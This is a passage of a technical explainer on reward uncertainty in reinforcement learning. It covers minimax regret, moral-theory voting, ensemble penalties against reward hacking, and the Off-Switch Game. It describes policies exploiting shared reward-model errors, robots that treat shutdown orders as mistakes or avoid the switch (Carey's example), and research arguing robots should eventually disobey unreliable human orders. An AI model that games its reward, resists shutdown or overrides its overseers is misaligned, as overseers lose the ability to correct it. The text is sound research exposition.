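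Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore measure rewards relative to a reference, and they tried three. The first gives the robot's starting position a reward of 0 under every candidate, so the robot tends to stay put when it is very uncertain. The second uses the average features of the robot's behaviour in training, which makes familiar behaviour the safe default. The third subtracts a measure of the total reward available under each candidate, so the robot looks for a path that compares well with the alternatives whichever candidate is right. The training reference worked best in Lavaland, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. The researchers expected the best reference to depend on the situation.

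The same problem is the reason for centring the members of an ensemble before taking their lowest score.

### Minimax regret

Another solution is to compare each policy with the best one available under the same reward function. Regan and Boutilier use this idea in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), where the agent knows only a set $\mathcal R$ of possible reward functions. A policy's maximum regret is its largest shortfall from the best possible return under any function in the set. The agent picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret:

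$$\min_\pi\;\max_{R\in\mathcal R}\;\Big[\max_{\pi'}V^{\pi'}(R)-V^{\pi}(R)\Big]$$

Adding a constant to all returns under one reward function doesn't change regret, because it raises the best return and the policy's return by the same amount. In both versions of the table, B's maximum regret is 1.2 and C's is 0.8, so the agent picks C.

Minimax regret is also less cautious than worst-case choice. If C earned −0.2, an agent using worst-case choice with the original zero point would still pick it. But C's maximum regret would be 1.2 and B's only 0.8, so an agent minimising maximum regret would try B. Regan and Boutilier also use maximum regret to choose which questions to ask the user. Their program asks about the rewards that could reduce its maximum regret and stops when that regret is small enough, so it doesn't need to know the full reward function. In their tests, this took fewer questions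 and led to lower actual regret than a worst-case approach.

A related option in BROIL measures each policy against the demonstrator instead of the best possible policy. This also removes the constant, and it gives the agent a sensible default if the demonstrator is competent.

Minimax regret also has weaknesses. It ignores probabilities, so a far-fetched reward function can determine the choice. The choice can also depend on an option that the agent would never pick. Suppose the agent could also give a reply that earns 2 if people like B and −5 if they don't. It would never give this reply, because the reply's maximum regret is 5.2. But adding the reply raises C's maximum regret from 0.8 to 1.8 and leaves B's at 1.2, so the agent switches from C to B.

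Regret also requires the reward functions to share a scale. If we multiply every reward under the "people like B" hypothesis by 10, C's maximum regret rises to 8 and the agent picks B. Expected reward has the same problem. Since comparisons can leave the scale of reward undetermined, as they do for the Gaussian reward models described earlier, the decision may depend on an arbitrary choice of scale.

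### Voting between moral theories

The problem of scale is hardest when the candidate reward functions come from different moral theories. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) considers an agent that is unsure whether to follow utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total well-being, or a deontological theory, which forbids certain acts whatever their results. The agent assigns each theory a credence, or probability of being right. If both theories used the same units, the agent could average their rewards, weighted by credence. But nobody knows how many units of well-being equal one broken rule. Measuring well-being in millionths of a unit would multiply the utilitarian rewards by a million, and they would then determine nearly every choice.

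Ecoffet and Lehman instead combined the theories by voting, on the principle that a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on the size of the values it assigns. They tested two voting systems on the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will hit $X$ people unless the agent diverts it onto a track where it will hit one. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while the deontological theory counts only people whom the agent harms by acting.

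In Nash voting, each theory gets the same budget of votes for an episode, and the agent multiplies those votes by the theory's credence. Each theory is a separate player, trained to maximize value as that theory defines it. With only one decision, both players cast all their votes for their preferred action, so the theory with the higher credence wins whether $X$ is 2 or 1,000. The stakes did affect the result when an episode contained two decisions, because a player could save votes for the more important one.

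Nash voting also rarely selects a compromise. In another version of the trolley problem, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing. Utilitarianism ranks pushing first and deontology ranks it last. Diverting is acceptable under both, but Nash voting almost never chose it.

Variance voting eliminates tactical voting. Each theory's votes are its expected returns for the available actions, minus their mean and divided by their standard deviation. The variance is averaged over all the situations the agent meets, so a theory has more influence in situations where more is at stake for it. Suppose $X$ is equally likely to be 2 or 10. The utilitarian vote for diverting over doing nothing is 0.31 when $X=2$ and 2.81 when $X=10$, and the deontological vote against it is 2 in both cases. With equal credences, the agent does nothing when there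 are two people and diverts the trolley when there are ten. Multiplying either theory's returns by a million doesn't change the votes. Variance voting also produced the compromise that Nash voting failed to produce.

An irrelevant option can change the result of variance voting, as it can with minimax regret. Ecoffet and Lehman added a doomsday button worth −300 under the utilitarian theory and −10 under the deontological one. Pressing it is never the best choice under either theory, but the button increases the spread of the utilitarian returns much more than that of the deontological returns, which shrinks the utilitarian votes on everything else. The utilitarian vote for saving ten people falls to 0.06 against a deontological vote of 0.22, and the agent now lets them die. Nash voting wasn't affected. A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow implies that some such defect is unavoidable,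 because any deterministic voting system that respects unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant options must let one voter decide everything.

These were small grid worlds with fixed credences, and Ecoffet and Lehman don't recommend one system over the other. They advise averaging theories that share a scale before holding any vote, and the earlier lava example shows why. Averaging favours the detour, although the lava is 90% likely to be harmless. Variance voting on this single decision would give the two hypotheses equally strong votes before weighting by probability, so crossing the lava would win by nine votes to one.

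## Whether penalising uncertain rewards prevents reward hacking

The cautious rules in the previous section suggest a remedy for reward hacking. If a reward model is uncertain about the replies it overrates, lowering uncertain rewards should stop a policy from exploiting the model's mistakes.

Penalising uncertainty prevents reward hacking only if the reward models disagree about the overrated response. Response C from the first section was a strange reply that the reward model overrated. In the earlier ensemble example, five reward models gave it a mean score of 2 with a standard deviation of 4.8. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean gives −2.8, and the policy almost never produces C. If the five scores were instead 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11, the standard deviation would be 0.7, and subtracting it would lower C's probability under a weak KL penalty only from 81% to 68%.

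A penalty therefore works only if estimated uncertainty is high where the reward is wrong. This must stay true during training, which favours replies with a high penalised reward and so tends to find errors with low estimated uncertainty. The penalty must also not apply to replies that are unfamiliar because they are unusually good.

### The first tests of ensembles

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of people, so they could measure the "true" reward exactly. This model labelled pairs of replies to 46,000 prompts, and they trained five smaller reward models (44 million parameters each in the main experiments) on the labels. The five differed only in the random starting values of their last layer and the order of their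 training data. In a second version, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

They compared a single reward model with the three ensemble rules from the previous section (the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a variance penalty). They first used best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ replies and the system returns the highest-scoring one. With $n$ up to 12,500, all three ensemble rules gave a final true reward about 30% higher than the single model did, or about 75% higher when labels were flipped. The true reward never declined under the two pessimistic rules, but under the mean it eventually declined when labels were flipped.

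Reward hacking was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. The pessimistic rules reduced the decline in true reward, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. With a single reward model, the penalty needed a weight of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably.

Coste and colleagues also measured how much the five reward models disagreed. With flipped labels, the variance between the models' rewards grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximised the mean reward, but only about 20% when the objective also penalised variance. This alone shows only that the policy kept to responses on which the models agreed, as the penalty encourages. The penalised policy's higher true reward is the evidence that agreement was a good guide to true reward in this experiment.

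However, the set-up favoured ensembles. Randomly flipped labels don't push all five models towards the same mistake, whereas a bias shared by human annotators would. Any bias in the 7-billion-parameter model also counted as part of the true reward.

### Human data and shared errors

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and reached a less favourable conclusion. They built ensembles of five reward models that had either shared or separate pretraining. The table shows the results of training a chatbot against their smallest reward models, which had 220 million parameters, at three strengths of the KL penalty. A larger reward model scored the chatbot's replies.

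| Reward used in training | KL weight 0.1 | KL weight 0.05 | KL weight 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Shared pretraining, mean | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Shared pretraining, mean minus standard deviation | 1.43 | 1.59 | 0.24 |
| Separate pretraining, mean | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Separate pretraining, mean minus standard deviation | 1.34 | 1.70 | 0.64 |

Ensembles of reward models delayed the collapse, and pretraining the models separately delayed it further. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean reward helped a little at the weaker KL penalties when the models shared their pretraining, but made results worse when they didn't. With separately pretrained reward models of 3 billion parameters and a KL weight of 0.025, subtracting the standard deviation made almost no difference (2.55 with the mean alone and 2.53 with the subtraction, against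 2.32 with a single model).

The pattern was similar for best-of-n sampling. With the 3-billion-parameter models, the summary that a single reward model picked from 64 beat the starting model's summary 85.3% of the time. Picking by the mean score of five separately pretrained reward models raised this to 90.0%, and subtracting the standard deviation of their scores from the mean gave 89.5%.

So most of the benefit in these experiments came from averaging, which gives a more accurate reward without estimating uncertainty. A fair test of an uncertainty penalty has to compare it with the plain mean of the same models. Coste and colleagues' experiment with flipped labels is the best evidence for a penalty by that standard.

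Reward models trained in the same way can disagree widely. Two of the 3-billion-parameter models with separate pretraining chose the same best summary out of 64 only 26% of the time, compared with 43% for two with shared pretraining. During reinforcement learning, different models' rankings of the policy's summaries also became less alike, so disagreement within an ensemble reflects some of the change in those summaries.

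Yet the policies exploited several features that every model in the ensemble rewarded, and penalising disagreement between the models can't prevent that. In the chatbot data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies contained a list. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's replies did. Policies trained for summary quality wrote summaries twice as long and copied passages twice as long from the original. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers.

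The model used for evaluation can share these errors too. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated replies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. They also had PaLM 2, a Google language model that hadn't been trained on that data, compare the replies. PaLM 2's comparisons revealed more reward hacking than the larger reward model's scores did.

### What averaging removes

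Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) explain this mathematically in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. Suppose a developer trains $n$ reward models independently by the same process, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward model that process produces. One policy is optimal for the ensemble's mean and another is optimal for $\bar r$. The expected difference between their true rewards shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. A large enough ensemble therefore gives the ideal policy if $\bar r$ is the true reward. But if every model tends to overrate lists, $\bar r$ overrates them too, and adding models only brings the ensemble closer to that error.

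Reward errors that remain after penalising uncertainty can still do a lot of damage. Under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, overrating a reply by $\delta$ multiplies its odds relative to a correctly scored reply by $e^{\delta/\beta}$. An error of 2 multiplies the odds by 7.4 when $\beta=1$ and by about 3,000 when $\beta=0.25$.

The theorem assumes bounded rewards, and its guarantee can be weak. The worst-case bound contains the factor $e^{2M/\beta}/\beta$, where $M$ is the largest possible size of a reward. With $M=5$ and $\beta=1$, this factor is about 22,000, which makes the guarantee almost useless for an ensemble of five. The theorem also applies to the best possible policy under the KL penalty. In experiments by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, best-of-n sampling came close to that policy's reward, but three common training algorithms stayed well below it. The experiments didn't include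 ensembles, and the proof covers only the mean, so it gives no reason to expect subtracting a measure of disagreement to help further.

### A cheaper estimate and a less pessimistic penalty

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, avoid the computation that an ensemble needs by calculating uncertainty from the final embedding of a single reward model, much as the Bayesian linear head does. For a reply with embedding $e$, the uncertainty is

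$$b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1}e},\qquad M=\lambda I+\sum_i e_i e_i^\top$$

where the sum includes both replies in every training comparison and $b$ sets the level of caution.

This formula treats each reply as if someone had rated it on its own. If both replies in every comparison are polite, the comparisons contain no information about how much reward politeness deserves, but the formula still counts them as evidence about it. It will therefore understate the uncertainty about a reply so polite that it becomes fawning. The Bayesian linear head avoids this problem by using the differences between embeddings.

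Their training method, AdvPO, applies the penalty to the policy as a whole instead of to each reply. An imaginary adversary picks one alternative set of last-layer weights, within the range that the data allows, to make the policy look as bad as possible compared with a set of reference replies. Let $g$ be the average embedding of the policy's replies minus that of the reference replies. Solving the adversary's problem gives the objective

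$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\hat r]-b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g}-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\hat r$ is the ordinary estimated reward.

Suppose the policy is more formal than the reference in answers to lawyers and less formal by the same amount in answers to teenagers, and the reward model's estimate of the value of formality is uncertain. A penalty on each reply would discourage both changes. AdvPO doesn't penalise them because they cancel in $g$: if formality is worth less than the model estimates, the policy loses on one group what it gains on the other. AdvPO is therefore less pessimistic than a per-reply penalty, but it relies on the same weights applying to everyone. If lawyers dislike formality and teenagers like it, both changes are mistakes, and no adversary limited to one set of weights can represent that.

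The reference replies also provide the zero point that a pessimistic rule needs. They can be either good answers written by people or the starting model's own answers.

Zhang and colleagues report that their uncertainty estimate tracked the gap between estimated and true reward in a simulation where they knew both. They also report that AdvPO improved a chatbot and a summariser more than standard training and earlier uncertainty penalties did, as judged partly by people. The mathematical justification assumes an infinitely wide network and leaves a constant error that the method doesn't account for. Like the other last-layer methods, AdvPO can't detect errors that the embedding doesn't record.

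### Intervals for group-based training

Many developers now use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). For each prompt, the policy writes a group of replies. The algorithm calculates each reply's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the reply's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. It then makes replies with positive advantages more likely. One wrong score can therefore change every reply's advantage. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a prompt asking for a brief tip. A concise reply scores 8, a rambling one full of buzzwords scores 20, and the group of four averages 9. The concise reply gets an advantage of −0.15 and the rambling one gets +1.66.

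Their method, UARM, trains the reward model to predict quantiles of people's ratings and turns them into an interval for each reply. It sets aside some of the rated data and adjusts the intervals until they contain about 90% of those ratings, a technique called conformal prediction. UARM treats a wide interval as a sign of noise. It subtracts the average noise variance from the variance of the group's rewards, and multiplies each advantage by

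$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}+\sigma^2_{\text{noise},i}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}$ is the variance that remains and $\sigma^2_{\text{noise},i}$ is the noise variance for reply $i$.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 10 for the rambling reply and 1 for the other three. The rambling reply's advantage falls from 1.66 to 0.40, as intended, but the concise reply's advantage also falls, from −0.15 to −0.22. This happens because UARM compares every reply with the unweighted mean, which the wrong score has raised, and dividing by the smaller signal deviation enlarges the concise reply's shortfall. Weighting the mean by reliability too would avoid this.

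According to the abstract, UARM reduces reward hacking, but the experiments include no policy training. They test how well 13 methods predict ratings on the half of the test data where each method reports the least uncertainty. On HelpSteer, UARM explained 54% of the variance in ratings, compared with 53% for the best rivals, 40% for an ensemble, and 36% for a reward model that has no uncertainty estimates and was tested on a random half. UARM also came first on the other two datasets, by 2 to 3 percentage points.

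These results suggest that the intervals identify unreliable scores on familiar data. The 90% coverage guarantee depends on new replies resembling the data used to set the intervals, and training the policy changes the replies. Even on familiar data, an interval method can be wrong every time about a kind of reply that appears once in a thousand and still cover 90% overall. A policy that exploits the reward model may come to produce mostly that kind of reply. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe change in the replies may make the intervals less reliable.

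### Traps in small worlds

The 2026 paper *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* trains policies only in grid worlds and on simulated robots. Its method, UARD, keeps five estimates of an action's value and collects ratings from three simulated annotators. At the standard settings, it divides the mean estimate by $1+\sigma_m+\sigma_h$, where $\sigma_m$ is the standard deviation of the five estimates and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the ratings.

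In the grids, reaching a goal earns 10, each ordinary step subtracts 0.1, and trap cells give a proxy reward of 4 although the designer wants the agent to avoid them. On a 10-by-10 grid with three traps, a standard agent entered traps about 4,290 times in the last 100 episodes, while UARD entered them 274 times, or 93.6% less often. Three other methods, which limit how fast the policy changes or how far it can stray from its data, did no better than the standard agent.

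The simulation is weak evidence about reward hacking in general, because it was set up so that uncertainty is high where the reward is wrong. One simulated annotator's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.0 at traps and 0.2 elsewhere, so the annotators disagree more at traps. On the smallest grid, removing the annotators' signal raised UARD's trap visits from about 0 to 4, while a standard agent made 16. The ensemble therefore helped even without the annotators, but real proxy rewards might not produce the same disagreement.

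It is also doubtful that UARD still did its task. On the 10-by-10 grid, its mean reward was 1.23, while an agent that walked straight to the goal would earn about 8. On the smallest grid, the paper reports a true return of −4.0 for UARD, exactly what an agent earns by wandering for all 40 steps without reaching the goal. The paper also reports an observed return of 9.1 and a gap of 3.2 between the two returns, but they differ by 13.1.

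Dividing by uncertainty has the wrong effect on negative values, which is another form of the zero-point problem. An action worth −4 scores −2 if the divisor is 2, so uncertainty makes a bad action look better. The paper's proofs that UARD discourages uncertain actions require the estimated value to be positive.

On one of the simulated robots, standard agents reached returns of about 350, while UARD reached about 110. The paper counts this as a success because a reference policy with smooth movements also scored about 110. But the comparison treats a high return as evidence of exploitation, so an agent that was worse at walking could look better aligned.

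### Does conservative training backfire?

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue that caution early in training can make later reward hacking worse. They trained three copies of the language model Qwen3-14B by direct preference optimisation, with $\beta$ set to 0.31, 1.00 or 2.38. A higher $\beta$ holds the policy closer to its reference. They then trained each copy further on school mathematics problems, using the mean score of three small reward models as the reward and measuring the true reward as the share of correct answers.

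Their measure of damage adds up the periods in which the proxy reward is ahead of accuracy, each relative to its starting value. This measure rose from 31 to 43 to 146 as $\beta$ increased. They suggest that a high $\beta$ makes replies less varied, which leads the policy into areas where the reward models disagree and are easy to exploit.

"Conservatism" in this experiment means only a strong pull towards the reference model. The experiment doesn't test an uncertainty penalty, because no reward was lowered for uncertainty. The same $\beta$ also set the strength of the KL penalty in the later training, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the early training from that of the later penalty.

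The damage measure has a flaw that could by itself explain the result. For the copy with the lowest $\beta$, the gap between relative proxy reward and relative accuracy fell to about −3 million. Accuracy can't exceed 1, so a gap that large implies division by a starting value close to zero, probably because the first accuracy check found no correct answers. Every later correct answer would then count as an enormous relative improvement, and the measure, which ignores negative gaps, would record almost no damage. By Sahoo and colleagues' definition, a negative gap means that accuracy has improved more than the proxy, yet they interpret the negative gaps as a sign that the proxy overestimates performance.

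Three results would also fall in increasing order by chance one time in six, and the paper reports no repeated runs. The measurements don't support the proposed explanation either. The randomness of the three copies' output was almost the same after the early training (0.81 to 0.82), and the most conservative copy's output later became slightly more random. Its replies were closer to the reward models' training data, not further away. The proof in the appendix shows that randomness rises with $\beta$, the opposite of the proposition it is meant to prove.

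The paper recommends keeping $\beta$ below about 1.08, a threshold derived by fitting a three-parameter curve to three data points. Conservative early training may sometimes do harm, but this experiment provides almost no evidence of it. In the same experiment, disagreement among the reward models rose slightly with $\beta$ (from 1.80 to 2.09) even as the replies moved closer to the training data, so greater disagreement does not always mean greater distance from that data.

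### When extreme errors are too common

Kwa and colleagues made a more general argument in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). They showed that a KL penalty can't prevent reward hacking if the reward model makes very large errors often enough on the reference model's own replies.

Suppose the chance that a reply's proxy reward is too high by more than $t$ is $1/t^2$, for any $t$ above 1, and that these errors are unrelated to the reply's true quality. One reply in a trillion is overrated by more than a million. A policy that gives such replies one time in a thousand raises its expected proxy reward by at least 1,000. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.02, and its true reward has hardly changed. With rarer and larger errors, a policy can have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and an arbitrarily small divergence without giving better answers.

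This happens with any heavy-tailed error, meaning one whose probability falls more slowly than exponentially as the error grows. With normally distributed errors, extreme errors are not worth seeking because the KL divergence rises much faster than the measured reward. If the standard deviation is 1, moving a small amount of probability to replies overrated by more than 10 raises the measured reward by about 10 per unit of probability moved, and the KL divergence by up to 53. For errors above 100, the increases are about 100 and 5,000. If true quality is also normally distributed and independent of the error, the best policy increases both. Weakening the KL penalty then keeps raising the true reward, though some of the measured improvement is error.

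Taking the lowest score in an ensemble makes extreme errors rarer, but they remain heavy-tailed. If five reward models make independent errors of the kind described, the chance that all five overrate a reply by more than $t$ is $1/t^{10}$. Raising the penalised reward by 1,000 in the same way now takes a KL divergence of about 0.13 instead of 0.02, so the policy has to move further but can still achieve this increase. If all five models share the same error, taking the lowest score doesn't protect against it.

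The argument fails for pessimism only if the penalty grows at least as fast as the error. The Bayesian linear head can produce such a penalty. In the earlier worked example, an inaccurate reply of length $L$ had an estimated reward of $0.49L$ and an uncertainty of $0.72L$. Subtracting the uncertainty gives $-0.23L$, so longer inaccurate replies receive lower penalised rewards. This works only because the embedding records length. Capping the reward is simpler and removes extreme errors, but it also stops rewarding any improvement beyond the cap.

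Kwa and colleagues found that the errors of the reward models they tested were consistent with light tails. Their argument is therefore a warning about rewards developers might use in future. It does not explain the hacking in the experiments above, which requires only ordinary errors shared by many replies.

### Rewards from tests and AI judges

Developers increasingly use rewards from programs that check answers, or from language models that judge them. An uncertainty penalty is hard to apply to a fixed set of software tests, because running the tests again gives the same score, which leaves no spread to penalise. This is true even if the program passes by recognising the test cases and would fail on anything else. A developer could write several independent sets of tests and treat them as an ensemble. This would expose a program that had adapted to one set, but not a fault that every set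 fails to check for.

An AI judge does give varying scores if a developer asks it to score the same answer several times. That variation measures the judge's inconsistency, but it is little help in detecting errors the judge makes every time. Disagreement between different judges may be more useful, but in the ROSA experiment described earlier, pessimistic rules were badly suited to a panel in which some judges rejected correct answers.

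The closest evidence comes from Eisenstein and colleagues' work on training a model to write factually accurate summaries. The reward came from classifiers that checked whether the source text supported the summary, much as an AI judge might. Ensembles improved results only slightly, and pretraining their members separately made little difference. The researchers suggest that because the goal was narrow, every model in the ensemble could favour the same simple strategy of writing short summaries with few details, which contain little that could be wrong.

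OpenAI's goblin problem might have been just as hard to catch with a penalty on uncertain rewards, because several reward models trained on the same signal would probably have given the creature words similar scores.

Researchers at Google, ByteDance and Xiaohongshu have worked on the methods in this section. Their papers report experiments on public datasets, but none describes a released chatbot trained with an uncertainty penalty.

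## Deferring to people because the reward is uncertain

When an option's reward is uncertain, a machine can leave the decision to someone who knows more about it instead of penalising the option. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that this uncertainty gives machines a reason to ask, to wait, and to let people switch them off. A machine that is certain of its goal has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can achieve almost nothing once it is off. But if a machine's goal is to give people what they want, and it is unsure what that is, someone reaching for the switch is evidence that it is about to do the wrong thing.

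### A game with a shared reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into a game. A human and a robot act in the same world, and a parameter $\theta$ describes what the human wants. Only the human knows $\theta$, so the robot has a probability distribution over it. At each step, both players receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which depends on the state, both of their actions and $\theta$. Because the robot's goal is to earn the human's reward, a robot that sees people making coffee every morning learns to bring them coffee instead of seeking coffee for itself.

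The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach the robot. In one example, the human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. If $\theta$ is 0.52, a human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips. A robot that initially considers all values of $\theta$ equally likely, and assumes the human ignored it, then concludes that $\theta$ is between 0.5 and 1 and makes 90 paperclips, for a total reward of 47.8. If the human instead makes one of each, the robot concludes that the two are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. The human gives up 0.04 on their own two items to gain 3.2 on the robot's.

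What the robot can infer from an action therefore depends on what the human would have done under other values of $\theta$. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) calls this a distinctive feature of such games, because the robot can't interpret a single action without a theory of the human's whole policy.

When two players each have private information, finding their best joint policy is usually intractable. Here the only private information is $\theta$, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could reduce the game to a problem for one decision-maker who tracks the state and the robot's probabilities for $\theta$. The reduced problem was still slow to solve. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) cut the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the human is perfectly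 rational.

### The Off-Switch Game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, applied the same framework to shutdown. A robot is considering an action that is worth $U$ to the human. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait, and the human then either lets it act or switches it off. The argument has five premises:

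- The robot's only goal is to maximise the human's reward.
- The robot doesn't know $U$ but has a probability distribution over it.
- The human knows $U$ and lets the robot act only if $U$ isn't negative.
- Waiting costs nothing, and the action is worth as much after permission as before.
- The robot has no other way to learn about $U$.

Suppose the action is to give reply B, which is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. Acting at once is worth 0 on average, as is switching off. If the robot waits, half the time the human approves B and the reward is 1, and half the time the human switches the robot off and the reward is 0. Waiting is therefore worth 0.5. In general, waiting beats the robot's next best choice by

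$$\Delta=\min\big\{\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)],\;\mathbb{E}[\max(-U,0)]\big\}$$

The first term is the advantage of waiting over switching off, and the second is the advantage of waiting over acting at once. Both are positive whenever the action could either help or do harm, even if the robot is fairly confident. If it is 90% sure that B is good, acting is worth 0.8 and waiting is worth 0.9. As its confidence approaches 100%, the advantage over acting at once shrinks to zero.

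This is another example of the value of information, since the robot learns from the human's decision whether $U$ is positive. If a random event such as a lightning strike shut the robot down, the shutdown would provide no information about $U$, and the robot would have no reason to allow it.

The value of deferring also depends on who holds the switch. Letting the present user decide is worth 0.5 for both reply A and reply B. But an overseer who decides for all users at once can't do better than chance with A, so deferring to the overseer about A is worth 0.

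### Imperfect judges

Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whether B is good or bad. Waiting is then worth $0.5-e$, so the robot waits as long as the human does better than chance. If the robot is 90% sure that B is good, waiting is worth $0.9-e$ and acting is worth 0.8, so it waits only if $e$ is below 0.1. When the stakes are equal, the robot defers only to someone who is less likely to be wrong than its own best guess. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is almost certain of what it should do and the toddler has poor judgement, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

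They mainly study a human who lets the robot act with probability $\sigma(U/\beta)$ and so makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With $\beta=1$ and rewards of ±1, the human is wrong 27% of the time, and a robot that is 90% sure its action is good acts without waiting for the human. With rewards of ±10, the human is wrong only 0.005% of the time, and the same robot waits. This assumption is generous to the human, because important decisions are often complicated and therefore easier to get wrong. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of human error and any beliefs about $U$, and proves that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

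A designer could try to make the robot defer more by making it less certain than the evidence justifies, but this can lower the robot's average reward. Suppose the evidence supports 90% confidence in B, the designer has the robot believe 50%, and $e$ is 0.2. The robot calculates that waiting is worth 0.3 and acting is worth 0, so it waits. It earns 0.7 on average, when acting would have earned 0.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations, and the loss grew with the number of actions the robot could choose from. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that technical fixes for shutdown carry a high "safety tax" in lost performance. It also argues that existing accounts of why AI systems would resist shutdown need substantial further assumptions and evidence before they can support fears of catastrophe.

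### Learning when to disobey

A robot that keeps learning from an imperfect human will eventually have reason to overrule them. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at each step and uses the orders to infer what the human wants. It proves that always obeying is the best policy only if the human is perfectly rational.

Suppose a user orders the chatbot each day to give either B or a neutral reply worth 0, and the orders are right 73% of the time. After eight orders for B and two against, the odds that B is good have risen from even to about 400 to 1. If the next order is against B, the odds fall to about 150 to 1. Giving B anyway then has an expected value of 0.99, while obeying is worth 0. In the long run, the best robot follows only the orders that are right. The less reliable the human is, the more the robot eventually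 gains from disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn what the human wants.

All this assumes the robot's list of candidate reward functions includes the right one. In simulations, robots whose candidates left out some of the features people cared about disobeyed too often, and some earned less than a robot that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient, and it still earned more than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include extra features rather than risk leaving some out.

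They also suggest a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless. For each one, it finds the candidate reward function that best explains that order alone, and checks whether the order is the best action under that function. An order that fails this check isn't the best action under any candidate. If orders often fail, features are probably missing, and the robot should go on obeying. In simulations, the test improved results when features were missing and did no lasting harm when they weren't. It works if the robot estimates the reward by choosing the function that makes the orders most probable, but not if it uses the posterior mean, which is the better estimate when the model is right. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

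### When the model contains a mistake

People want an off switch mainly in case a machine has a fault, but the same fault may remove the machine's reason to obey the switch. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows this with a robot whose reward function may contain a sign error. The robot can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky path worth $2-52\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so the robot values the risky path at $2+52\theta$. That is at least 2 for either value of $\theta$, so nothing the human says about $\theta$ can change the robot's choice. In the 5% of cases where the error is present and $\theta$ is 1, the human loses 50, which is enough to make the expected value of the whole game negative whatever the human does.

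Adding an off switch to the risky path doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to shut down when told to. The faulty robot is sure that continuing is good, so it treats the order to shut down as a mistake.

One reply is that the robot should also have been uncertain about its own formula. Suppose it had given the sign error a probability of 1%, and expected mistaken shutdown orders 0.5% of the time. An order to shut down would then raise the probability of the error to about 50%. Continuing would be worth about −11, so the robot would shut down. Carey answers that this protects only against errors the designers thought of. Protecting against every error would require the robot to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and exact reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable.

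The theory usually assumes that this problem doesn't arise. For example, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models an assistant that is uncertain about both a person's tastes and how consistently the person acts on them, but it assumes that the assistant and the person both know the correct prior distribution over tastes and consistency.

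Carey would rather hard-code the response to a shutdown order. In the example, the human can then order the safe path, and order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one, which is worth 0.9 on average. However, the faulty robot will, if it can, avoid places where people can reach the switch. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working robot shut itself down. Another option is to make the reward for shutting down equal to the reward the robot would have expected from continuing. This works if avoiding the switch slightly lowers the robot's reward, and fails if it slightly raises it. Carey concludes that designers need a small shutdown module whose code they can verify, in a system with no incentive to remove it. Nobody has yet shown how to ensure that a robot with an arbitrary mistake in its reward has no such incentive.

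### When there is nothing left to learn

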